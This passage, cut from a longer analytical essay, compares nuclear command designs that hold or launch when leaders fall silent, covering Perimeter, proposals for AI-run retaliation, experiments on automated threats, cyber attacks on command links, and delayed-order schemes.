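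Thompson treats the system's secrecy as support for the claim, since the enemy does not need to know about a device that reassures its owners. A sceptical KPBS interviewer said the Reagan administration had publicised its missile defence programme as a deterrent, so it seemed odd that the Soviets would hide theirs. Thompson replied in part that Soviet officials kept almost everything secret, even from their own arms negotiators, and feared that the United States would disable or trick a system it knew about. These more ordinary reasons could explain the secrecy without any theory of restraint.

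Even if the claim is true, the Soviet argument gives little support to default-to-launch, though it is a good argument for transfer on silence. A leader can wait if retaliation is assured by any means. Submarines at sea can have the same calming effect, provided that somebody can still order them to fire. Yarynich did not want a machine that fired by itself. When Thompson asked what would happen if several accidents together made Perimeter falsely detect a war, he replied that a person would still have to act.

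### An American dead hand

The best-known recent proposal goes further than Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that new weapons are leaving American presidents too little time to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could follow winding routes at low altitude and destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected an attack.

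Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies before turning to automation:

- The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It would have to accept many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it responded. It would also have to redesign a modernisation plan that was already due to cost $494 billion over ten years.
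- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they call antithetical to American values.
- It could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little time and an interest in arms control. This would fail if a single nuclear power, such as China, refused to negotiate.

In Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An artificial intelligence system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. It would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, whether the president was dead, undecided or reachable by telephone, so the leader's silence plays no part, despite the article's title. Lowther and McGiffin describe no veto, and they say the system would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch".

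The proposal met scepticism at once. In *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) summarised it as giving artificial intelligence "control over the launch button". Even a speaker in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* who thought AI suitable for almost the entire nuclear command system made an exception for releasing nuclear weapons automatically with no human on the loop.

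The weapons Lowther and McGiffin fear most are the hardest to detect. If the sensors give only a faint or late track, the computer has to launch on weaker evidence than today's officers would demand. Lowther and McGiffin admit that such a system would have no real nuclear wars to learn from, unlike a program that teaches itself the game of Go by playing it repeatedly. They expect AI to ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree".

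Critics can also question whether the shortage is as dangerous as the article suggests, since submarines at sea would survive. Lowther and McGiffin can partly answer that the submarines would still need an order. But senior commanders authorized in advance could give that order, and the article does not consider them. The case might be stronger for a country with less warning time and fewer secure submarines. *Nukes and AI*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

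### Kahn's doomsday machine

Supporters of default-to-hold argue that a country can usually still retaliate later if it holds by mistake, but it cannot undo a mistaken launch, and the country it attacked will probably respond.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, illustrated this position in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) with an imagined $10 billion device that could destroy all human life. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), noting that critics have often mistaken Kahn for an advocate of the machine.

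Kahn conceded that a doomsday machine looked almost ideal for deterring a direct attack. According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine does well on the first four. He objected that maximising the chance of successful deterrence is not enough, because "one must still examine the consequences of a failure". A doomsday machine's failure would kill too many people, too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Kahn thought that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender, than buy such a machine.

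Kahn also thought that building the machine might provoke rivals more than anything else a country could do short of attacking. As an example, he imagined a second version that enforced a published list of forbidden acts. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine with its own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

A supporter of default-to-launch can fairly object that nobody is proposing to destroy the Earth. An automated system could fire a limited salvo, and Lowther and McGiffin's would choose from a menu of responses. Kahn partly anticipated this objection with his Homicide Pact Machine, under which each country automatically destroys the other if deterrence fails. This is much closer to a real default-to-launch force. Its main advantage, he wrote drily, was that policy-makers preferred being killed by the other side to being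 killed by their own equipment. He thought it had many of the drawbacks of a machine that destroys the Earth, in a less extreme form.

A smaller salvo reduces the harm of a mistake, but the country it hit would see nuclear weapons exploding on its territory and might retaliate before learning that a computer had limited their number.

### Secret and doubted machines

A deterrent works only on an enemy who knows about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the title character complains that the Soviets kept their machine secret. Perimeter had the same flaw. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, said "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than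 that" when Thompson described the system to him.

Lowther and McGiffin, by contrast, write that the United States learned of Perimeter and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, the system did deter, at least for a time. But they do not say when this happened, and their account is hard to reconcile with what Shultz and Woolsey remembered.

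Announcing the machine would not be enough to deter an enemy, who might think it a bluff. Schelling saw this difficulty in any threat of general war, because an enemy would expect the American government to reconsider and find a reason to offer another chance. A government could try to prove that the machine works, but the demonstration might also help an enemy find a way to disable it. Even so, by 2009 Yarynich wanted Russia to discuss Perimeter openly so that it could deter future enemies.

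Supporters of default-to-hold also argue that a deterrent is credible if an enemy cannot count on restraint, even if human retaliation is not certain. Schelling makes a similar point about President Kennedy's warning in October 1962 that a nuclear missile fired from Cuba would bring a full response against the Soviet Union. Even if Kennedy had promised a measured response, Schelling argues, a single explosion might still have led to all-out war, because no government can guarantee its own moderation. Even a small chance of retaliation might deter an attacker facing hundreds of surviving warheads.

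### Who holds the last chance in a false alarm

Schelling's argument for giving up the choice depends on the enemy understanding what will trigger the response and being in control of its own actions. Even if both conditions hold, the argument fails in a false alarm, because the enemy has no attack to call off and may not know that a countdown has begun. The last chance to avoid disaster then belongs to the officer with the veto, who may not answer in time.

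The trigger can also come from someone the enemy does not control, like the wing commander in *Dr. Strangelove*. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, points out in a memoir extract carried by WTTW that a single bomb sets off the film's machine. The machine in Kahn's example had a threshold of five explosions, so that bomb would not have set it off. Raising the threshold protects against rogue officers and accidents, but an enemy that knows the threshold also knows how many weapons it can use without setting off the machine.

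A veto creates a similar trade-off. It lets the owner stop a mistaken launch, but it also restores some of the choice that the machine was supposed to remove. An enemy who knows about the veto can hope that a frightened leader will use it even during a real attack. A longer and more reliable veto window makes the system safer in a false alarm, but it also reduces how much the system adds to the credibility of the threat. A designer who wants the full benefit of commitment would have to leave the veto out.

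Schelling distinguishes between defending the homeland, which enemies expect a country to do even if it suffers terrible losses, and fighting for places abroad, where the country has to make its threat believable. Nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on one's own cities belongs with the first kind, so automation may add least to the credibility of the threat that its supporters care about most. It may add more when a government threatens nuclear war over something less vital, such as another country's territory.

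### Testing automated threats

Kahn thought neither superpower would build a doomsday machine, mainly because both had a lot to lose and wanted to preserve the status quo. A government that wants to change the status quo might see more use for one. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this possibility with three survey experiments in Britain.

The participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

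The experiments varied how Russia would carry out this threat. In the non-automated condition, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order to his military. In the automated condition, Putin also announces that an AI system will launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and the agencies confirm that the system is on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also said whether they would support Britain crossing it, which measured whether the threat worked.

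In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. The automated version said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, and the other version said that Putin would. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this stark wording might exaggerate the effect, since a real system could include a human override. They removed both statements for the second experiment, in February 2024, which had about 1,060 participants. The third, in October 2024, used the revised wording with 117 members of parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

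| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text give a computer the final decision? | Yes | No | No |
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about nine percentage points |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

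In the first experiment, 20% of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the non-automated threat. Between 42% and 47% of people in each condition were still willing to cross it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that automation would make Russia seem more threatening and raise support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat of either kind was already alarming.

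The results partly support the theory that automation makes people back down by making them more certain that the threat is real. Only the first experiment, which used the strongest wording, showed both effects. In the second experiment, people found the automated threat more believable but were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable.

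Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and preferred not to take the risk. They may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for voters. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test either explanation. The nine-point difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the MPs' support shifted by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

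An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports how participants reacted to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After this warning, the MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3%. Making the threat explicit raised that estimate by about four percentage points, whether or not a computer was involved, so for this group explicitness added more to the threat's credibility than automation did.

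In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an essay for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz say more simply that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The safer conclusion is that automation can strengthen a coercive threat in some circumstances, and that the size of the effect depends on the audience and on how clearly the machine is in control.

The experiments provide much less evidence about deterring a first strike. In the scenario, the trigger is a conventional operation in another country. Nobody has attacked Russia with nuclear weapons or tried to kill its leaders, and Putin is alive and able to give orders. The participants were deciding whether to help an ally, not whether to begin a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz leave open, for future research, whether automation would help deter an attack on a country's leadership.

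The scenario also leaves no doubt that the machine is on, because intelligence agencies confirm it. A real enemy might suspect a bluff, which would probably weaken the effect. Neither condition mentions a veto window, so the experiments cannot show how much credibility a default-to-launch system would lose by having one.

The findings still matter to the argument between the two defaults, because a machine that makes a defensive threat more believable could do the same for an invader's threat. Defenders of automated retaliation usually picture a country that wants to be left alone, and Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive. But a government that automated its forces for protection would have trouble persuading others that it had no wider purpose, and it would help make the technology respectable.

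### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is about facts, although the facts are hard to obtain. Suppose an enemy has a one in 1,000 chance each year of attacking a default-to-hold country, and a publicly known default-to-launch system would halve that chance. The system would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If it launches by mistake more often than that, it causes more nuclear wars than it prevents.

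The answer changes if the enemy already expects retaliation from submarines. Automation might then reduce the risk of attack by only 1%, preventing one attack every 100,000 years, and mistaken launches would have to be even rarer than that. No test programme could show that a warning system was so reliable. But if leaders would otherwise launch on warning, and the system made them willing to wait, its supporters could also count the mistaken launches it prevented, which is the benefit the Soviet designers claimed.

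These questions have factual answers, even if nobody knows them: how much automation deters, how often it would fail, how many submarines would survive and receive an order, and whether frightened leaders would wait. Two people who agreed on all the answers could still choose different defaults, because they might disagree about the value of retaliating once deterrence has failed.

The loss threshold described earlier depends heavily on the value placed on retaliation. Someone who sees no good in retaliation counts a missed response as no loss, which raises the threshold to 100%. No evidence of an attack, however strong, would then justify a launch.

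People who see no good in retaliation can still want an enemy to expect it. They can bluff, leave the decision to a human so that the enemy can't rule retaliation out, or build a machine that will retaliate automatically and hope it never does. Building the machine makes sense only if the extra deterrence is worth the risk that it will kill millions of people for no purpose.

Others see a purpose in retaliation beyond destroying any weapons the attacker has kept in reserve. They may regard it as just punishment or as a duty to the dead, and no data about warning systems could settle whether they are right. Zheleznyakov said of Perimeter that those who attacked would be punished whatever happened. Yarynich took pride in the system, but when Thompson asked whether he would launch if he were alone in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

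## How an adversary can exploit each default

An enemy can cause silence on purpose and choose when it happens. Advocates of each default usually treat silence as a misfortune that occurs because leaders have died, a relay station has failed or an officer has hesitated too long.

Even occasional interference makes silence weaker evidence of an attack. In the earlier worked example, silence from the more reliable officer raised the probability of an attack to about 34%, because 50 of the 149 unanswered alarms were real. Suppose somebody blocks the officer's answer in another 1% of false alarms. The unanswered false alarms double from 99 to 198, and the probability falls to about 20%. Launching had the lower expected loss only above 25%, so the better default is now to hold, but the system's owner might never learn that anything had changed.

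### What each attacker gains

If a country cannot launch its missiles without an order, its enemy has a reason to kill the people who give it or to cut the links that carry it. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare and information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage, and according to one account it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

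An attack meant to block a launch order has to succeed almost completely. Suppose the order could travel by four independent routes, and the attacker has a 90% chance of closing each one. The attacker would close all four only about 66% of the time, which leaves roughly a one in three chance that the order gets through. That risk should deter an attacker who is content with peace, but it might not deter one who already expects to be attacked and sees striking first as the lesser danger.

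Under default-to-launch, killing the leaders or cutting their communications would leave no one able to stop the missiles, so an attacker has a reason to leave the leaders alive and their telephones working. The automated system would be a safer target. Lindsay points out that hackers might defeat an automatic deterrent like the one in *Dr. Strangelove* by disconnecting its sensors or disabling the commands that trigger the counterattack.

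A cut link is most dangerous if the system treats loss of contact as an alarm, because the cut alone can then start a launch. If the countdown begins only when sensors report an attack, a cut link has no effect until they do, but during a false alarm it prevents humans from vetoing the launch.

A government or terrorist group that wants two nuclear powers to fight each other could exploit either version without forging a launch order or persuading anyone to turn a key. Lindsay's list of ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear war includes false-flag operations, in which a third party makes its attack look like someone else's. He also mentions nihilists who might trigger an automatic system on purpose, and hackers who might trigger it by mistake while inside the network for another reason.

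Lindsay stresses that these networks are hard to get into. An intruder needs long reconnaissance, detailed knowledge of the equipment and some idea of how its operators will react. It would also want military forces to fall back on if the operation failed, so he expects most intruders to be nuclear powers. That makes a deliberate plot by a small group less likely, but it does little to rule out an accident, since nuclear powers have good reasons to spy on one another's command systems and could damage them unintentionally while doing so.

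Senator Gallego raised a similar concern about conventional weapons in a 2026 letter to the defence secretary, which his office released. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' efforts to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons. He worried that the United States could lose its bases and overflight rights in allied countries because of such incidents.

If the leader's silence transfers the decision to officers in a bunker, an attacker can change who decides by isolating the leader. The officers probably know less than the leader about the diplomacy before the attack, and may have no way to speak to the enemy. An attacker might isolate the leader in the hope that the officers will hesitate, but their instructions may be harsher than anything the leader would have ordered. Before President Johnson narrowed the American predelegation plan in October 1968, a Soviet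 attack that killed the president would have removed the person best placed to order less than a full nuclear response.

| Design | Attacker | Aim | Effect of causing silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-to-hold | An enemy planning a first strike | Prevent retaliation | No retaliation if every route for an order fails |
| Default-to-hold | A third party | Start a war between two others | No launch by itself, but leaders who fear losing contact may order one early |
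| Default-to-launch | An enemy planning a first strike | Avoid retaliation | Removes the veto, so the enemy does better to leave the links intact |
| Default-to-launch | A third party | Start a war between two others | Can turn a false alarm into a launch, or cause one directly if lost contact counts as an alarm |
| Transfer on silence | An enemy planning a first strike | Delay retaliation, or reach a more hesitant decision-maker | Officers with less information decide, and may launch more than the leader would have |
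| Transfer on silence | A third party | Start a war between two others | Launches nothing unless the new decision-maker also believes there is an attack |

### Why an outage can look like an attack

According to the journalist Marc Ambinder, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), the Minuteman squadron in Wyoming entered a status called "LF Down" ("launch facility down") when it lost contact with its 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes on 23 October 2010. The status also affected security protocols at the silos, including those concerning intruders.

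The outage lasted longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia. Four days later, the Associated Press (2010) reported that the Air Force and Strategic Command were still investigating the cause and believed a computer component had failed. Arms Control Wonk had attributed the outage to a power failure. A Pentagon spokesman, Colonel Dave Lapan, called the outage a technical problem and "not a significant disruption", and the Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles.

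There is no sign that anyone took the outage for an attack. It happened in peacetime, it affected a single squadron, and the crews could see that their own bunkers were intact. The missiles needed launch votes, so losing contact with them did not launch any. If the missiles had been built to fire after an alarm unless the crews sent a veto, the crews could not have stopped a launch triggered by a false alarm that morning, even though they were alive and alert.

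A crisis would remove some of these reassuring signs, especially if conventional fighting had begun. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, explains that early missile warning used to depend on a few satellites that rarely supported conventional operations. Digital sensors and the centres that process their data now often serve both missile warning and conventional operations. The nuclear security expert James Acton calls this sharing entanglement. He argues that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side could have strong reasons to attack the other's shared systems to win the conventional battle, and that doing so could badly damage the other's nuclear command. Acton adds that scholars have paid little attention to the danger from strikes on American systems.

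A country might destroy a satellite ground station to stop its enemy from guiding conventional missiles. If the station also carries messages from the enemy's president to a nuclear command post, the officers there lose contact. They would see the same dead line if the station's power had failed, or if the strike were the first step in an attempt to kill the president. To tell these cases apart, they need to know whether the president is alive, what else the attacker has hit and what the attacker intended, but they have lost one of their ways of finding out.

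An attacker can also corrupt the messages on a working line. Schneider considers this both more likely and more dangerous than an attack that disables a command centre, because operators who discover a few false reports may stop trusting the whole network. Officers might then reject a genuine order or veto, which would have the same effect as receiving no message.

### War games with a cyber weapon

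No government has publicly reported how its leaders would use a chance to cut an enemy's nuclear command links. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gave 580 players in 115 teams that choice in a game. They ran it at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory, in several countries and online. About 71% of the players were American, and most were senior professionals, though only 15% reported expertise in cyber operations and 16% in nuclear matters.

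Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear neighbour called "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and threatened to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep the region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario and chose from 16 kinds of action. Nobody played Other State, and a team's choices in the first scenario did not affect the second.

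Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had an exploit, a cyber weapon with "a high probability of success" that would stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. The second had a vulnerability, meaning Other State had such a weapon against them. The third had both, and the fourth had neither.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
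|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half as many | Had none | Had none |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Had none | Had none |
| Launched a nuclear attack, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Launched a nuclear attack, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Having a vulnerability of their own made teams more cautious about using the exploit in the first scenario, but not in the second. The exploit was so attractive that a little over 30% of the teams that didn't have it still included it in their second plan.

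Only 9% of all second-scenario games included a nuclear attack. That is about ten teams at most, so the gap between 21% and 11% comes from a few teams and could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between teams with an exploit and teams without one. If half the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the probability that nine nuclear attacks would all come from that half is about 1 in 500.

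The written plans suggest that the exploit mattered because teams saw it as useful for counterforce campaigns, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 43 teams described such a campaign. Twenty discussed using the exploit, 19 more combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes, and only four planned a campaign without it. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They had described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability.

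No team with only a vulnerability launched a nuclear attack, although many nuclear strategists would predict that a leader who fears losing control of the missiles will feel pressure to use them first. Among players in that group, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear restraint. Several said they doubted that their weapons would work.

Schneider and colleagues write that many vulnerable teams protected themselves by changing the default, through predelegation or automation, though they give no count. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another told lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell Other State about the order. That order might deter Other State from using its exploit, but it would also let anyone else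 who broke into the network start a nuclear war.

The game therefore gives some support to both halves of the strategic argument. Players who believed they could stop an enemy from launching were tempted to attack, and players who feared being stopped themselves moved towards designs that a third party could trigger. But Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one is likely to be, to test the worst case. And since the exploit stopped Other State from launching, every team that had it faced what was in effect a default-to-hold enemy. The game had no group whose enemy had announced that its missiles would launch if its command links failed. If the theory is right, far fewer players in such a group would use the exploit.

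### Uncrewed aircraft that lose their link

Armed forces already have to write rules for what a system does when no human command arrives, in a more ordinary case. An uncrewed aircraft flown by radio sometimes loses contact with its operator, so before take-off somebody programs it to return to base by a planned route, circle at a set point until it regains contact or its fuel runs low, or continue its mission.

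These rules govern flight, and an armed aircraft needs a separate rule for its weapons. It can continue along its route by default but keep its weapons locked unless a human permits an attack. If it may also attack without further permission, a lack of orders no longer prevents an attack.

An enemy that can jam communications can exploit whichever default it expects. An aircraft programmed to return when it loses its link will go home, and one programmed to loiter will stay out of the battle until the jamming ends. If 80 of 100 attack drones lose their links and turn back, the enemy has stopped most of the raid without shooting anything down. The drones' commander will want the next hundred to continue without a link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes this as the expected military use of lethal autonomous weapons, which could operate where communications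 are degraded or denied and existing systems might not be able to. It adds that American policy does not prohibit developing or using them.

If a weapon is allowed to continue after jamming cuts its link, an operator who learns that the target is a school, or that a ceasefire has begun, cannot call it back. Much again depends on what the operator had decided before the link failed. A missile that finishes its flight to a target chosen by a human is carrying out a positive command, while an aircraft that searches for a new target is relying on a much more general permission.

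The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to allow for "degraded or lost communications". In those conditions, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised human had not already selected.

The policy section of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, does not repeat this rule. It keeps a more general rule from that text, that a weapon must stop or obtain further input if it cannot complete an engagement as intended. Without a link, the weapon cannot obtain input, so in that case it must stop. But if the commander sent it into a jammed area expecting it to work alone, the engagement can still go as intended after the link is lost, and the general rule lets the weapon continue.

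Other parts of the 2023 directive limit this freedom. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and a second round of approval before fielding. Weapons must also work as expected against adversaries who use countermeasures, which would include jamming. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the directive's glossary lists "communications degradation" among the possible causes of a failure, and the directive requires designers to minimise the consequences of failures. Designers therefore have to plan for a lost link, but the policy section does not specify which default to choose.

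The gap matters most for weapons that are supervised remotely. The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, including networked ones that protect a base from another location. If the network fails, the supervisor can no longer intervene, even though the weapon was exempted as a supervised one.

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive will now be reviewed every year, its first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear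 to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

### Redundant links

The most obvious remedy is to make silence harder to cause. Schneider explains that a network of many small nodes joined by several routes, like the internet, can lose many nodes at random and still work, while a network that depends on a few large hubs may fail after losing one or two. Lindsay adds that back-up systems should differ from one another, because an enemy who finds a flaw in one can use it against every copy.

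Extra links also help by making an attacker less sure of success. That could matter a good deal if Schneider and colleagues are right that teams in their game attacked because they were confident in the exploit rather than because they were afraid. They recommend more resilient networks for this reason.

Redundancy has drawbacks besides its cost. Lindsay notes that different systems are hard to fit together and give their operators more to process. According to Schneider, a complex network also leaves its owner less certain where its own weaknesses are. Redundancy also raises the always/never dilemma again, because each route that can carry a genuine order or veto is another that an enemy might use to send a false one.

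Extra cables cannot replace a dead commander, and governments keep the number of command posts small partly so that no rogue officer can order a launch.

### Signals that the leaders are still there

A command post could also send an authenticated "still here" message at regular intervals, with silence defined as the failure of several messages to arrive. A secure code would make it very hard for an enemy to fake the leaders' survival, but the enemy could still cause silence just as easily by blocking the real messages.

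The designer must then decide how long a gap to tolerate. Any limit shorter than about 45 minutes would have counted the 2010 outage as silence. A limit of several days would outlast nearly all technical faults. It would suit a submarine, which can wait, but would be useless to a force that expects to lose its silos within half an hour.

A "still here" message also shows, at most, that someone with the right code was alive when it was sent, not that this person understood the warning or was free to decide. An automatic transmitter may keep sending the message after everyone in the room has died.

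A signal is safest when its absence leads only to another human step, as with Minuteman's six-hour prompt, or to another check, as with the roll call John Bower proposed. An enemy would gain much less by blocking either of these signals than by blocking one whose absence released the missiles.

### Independent evidence before silence counts

A stronger remedy is to ignore silence unless something else also indicates an attack, as Perimeter did according to the usual account. Consider the 248 unanswered alarms that remain once somebody has begun to interfere with the officer's answers, 50 of which are real. Suppose explosion detectors respond in 90% of the real attacks and in one false alarm in 1,000. If the system counts silence only when the detectors have responded, it acts on 45 real attacks and, on average, 0.2 false alarms. This raises the probability that an alarm it acts on is real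 from about 20% to more than 99%. However, the system ignores five real attacks and must wait until the first weapons have landed.

That calculation assumes that whatever causes the silence does not also affect the detectors, but in Barrett's scenario a single terrorist bomb near Moscow did both. Even so, a third party would now need a nuclear explosion or a convincing imitation of one, not just a broken communications link.

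Requiring evidence of a nuclear explosion also gives an enemy a way to avoid retaliation. It could try to kill the leaders and cut their links with conventional weapons alone. If it succeeded, the leaders could not order a launch, and the system would not trigger one because its detectors had registered no nuclear explosion. A designer can remove this weakness by accepting conventional strikes as evidence, as North Korea's law appears to do, but then an ordinary air raid on a shared headquarters might be enough to start a nuclear war.

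## Designs that combine the two defaults

A nuclear force can default to holding at one stage and to launching at the next. The 1961 Minuteman design worked this way. Nothing happened until a crew voted to launch, but the missiles then launched if the other crews stayed silent for six hours. Later proposals combine the defaults for a different reason, to give a president who has just heard of an attack an option besides launching at once or waiting.

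### An order that takes effect hours later

James Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, calls his proposal "decide under attack". He is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He concluded from watching many exercises that a president would very probably be unsure whether an attack was real. A president who sees only two choices, launching immediately or doing nothing, may then ignore a real attack or respond to a false one.

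Under his proposal, the president could order a response that would begin a few hours later. It would use submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off straight away, and any land-based missiles that survived. If the alarm was false, the command network would still be working and the president could cancel the order before anything launched. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order. A president who survived a real attack could change the response as more information came in.

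The design therefore defaults to hold until the president gives a positive command, and to launch afterwards. The effect of silence depends on who is silent and when:

| Who is silent | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Before giving any order | Nothing launches |
| The president | After giving the delayed order | The order stands unless a successor cancels it |
| The president and every successor | Until the delay runs out | The response begins |
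| A weapons crew | When the response is due | That crew's weapons stay where they are, if launching still takes a human act |

The proposal removes the president's fear of dying before giving the order. For a missile from Russia, a president has to decide by about minute 20, and the first warheads land at about minute 30. If the president gives an order at minute 20 with a three-hour delay, nearly three hours remain to cancel it after the warheads should have landed.

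Winnefeld's proposal does not remove the pressure to save the land-based missiles. A real attack would probably destroy most of them in their silos. Winnefeld accepts that loss but keeps the option of an immediate launch for a president who is certain. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, defends that option, arguing that an attacker who cannot rule it out may use thousands of warheads on empty silos. Chambers and colleagues add, in their IDA study, that a prompt strike could hit enemy forces before the enemy uses them. As long as the option exists, advisers can press an uncertain president to use it. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports critics' reply that a president who could not launch so quickly would have time to wait for better information.

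Once the order has reached the submarines, they can fire even if nobody in Washington is alive. Cancelling it requires a living person with authority, a working link and a receiver at every unit that holds the order. If ten units hold it and the cancellation has an independent 99% chance of reaching each one, it reaches all ten only about 90% of the time. Otherwise, at least one unit attacks a country that has done nothing. Repeating the message for hours should improve those odds, but a submarine that acknowledges it may give away its position.

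Winnefeld thinks the option could fail only if a false warning and a presidential order were followed by either the loss of the entire command network in peacetime or the president's incapacity with no successor at hand. He calls the odds minuscule, which they would be if these events were unrelated. But he also warns that a cyberattack might cause the false warning, and the same intruder might cut the links. The option also makes an order more likely, because a president who would have waited out a doubtful alarm may now give the order, expecting to cancel it later. Still, a network is much less likely to fail completely for several hours than for a few minutes.

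Winnefeld says his option differs from Russia's reported dead hand because the president would stay in control, but that is true only while the president is alive and in contact. If the president gives the order and then falls silent, the submarine crews would launch even without nuclear explosions or a further decision by officers in a bunker, both of which Perimeter requires in the usual account. Requiring the crews to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded would remove much of the remaining danger, but it would let an enemy who used only conventional weapons escape the response.

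### Switching the system on in a crisis

A designer can also leave an automatic system off in normal times, as the Soviet Union reportedly did with Perimeter. While the system is off, a failure to respond cannot trigger a launch. But it also offers no protection against a surprise attack, and an enemy who expects the leader to switch it on has a reason to strike before that happens.

Switching the system on only during crises reduces the risk of a mistaken launch by less than it reduces the system's running time. If a country has ten days of crisis a year, running the system only on those days cuts its running time by 97%. But if a mistaken launch is ten times as likely on a crisis day as on an ordinary one, the yearly risk falls by only 78%, because those ten days already accounted for much of it.

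Designers must also decide how the system switches off. If it stays on until a leader switches it off, a distracted government could leave it running after the crisis ends. Having activation lapse after 12 hours unless a leader renews it is safer in peacetime, but an enemy could kill the leaders with conventional weapons and wait for the system to switch off before using nuclear ones.

### A successor instead of a machine

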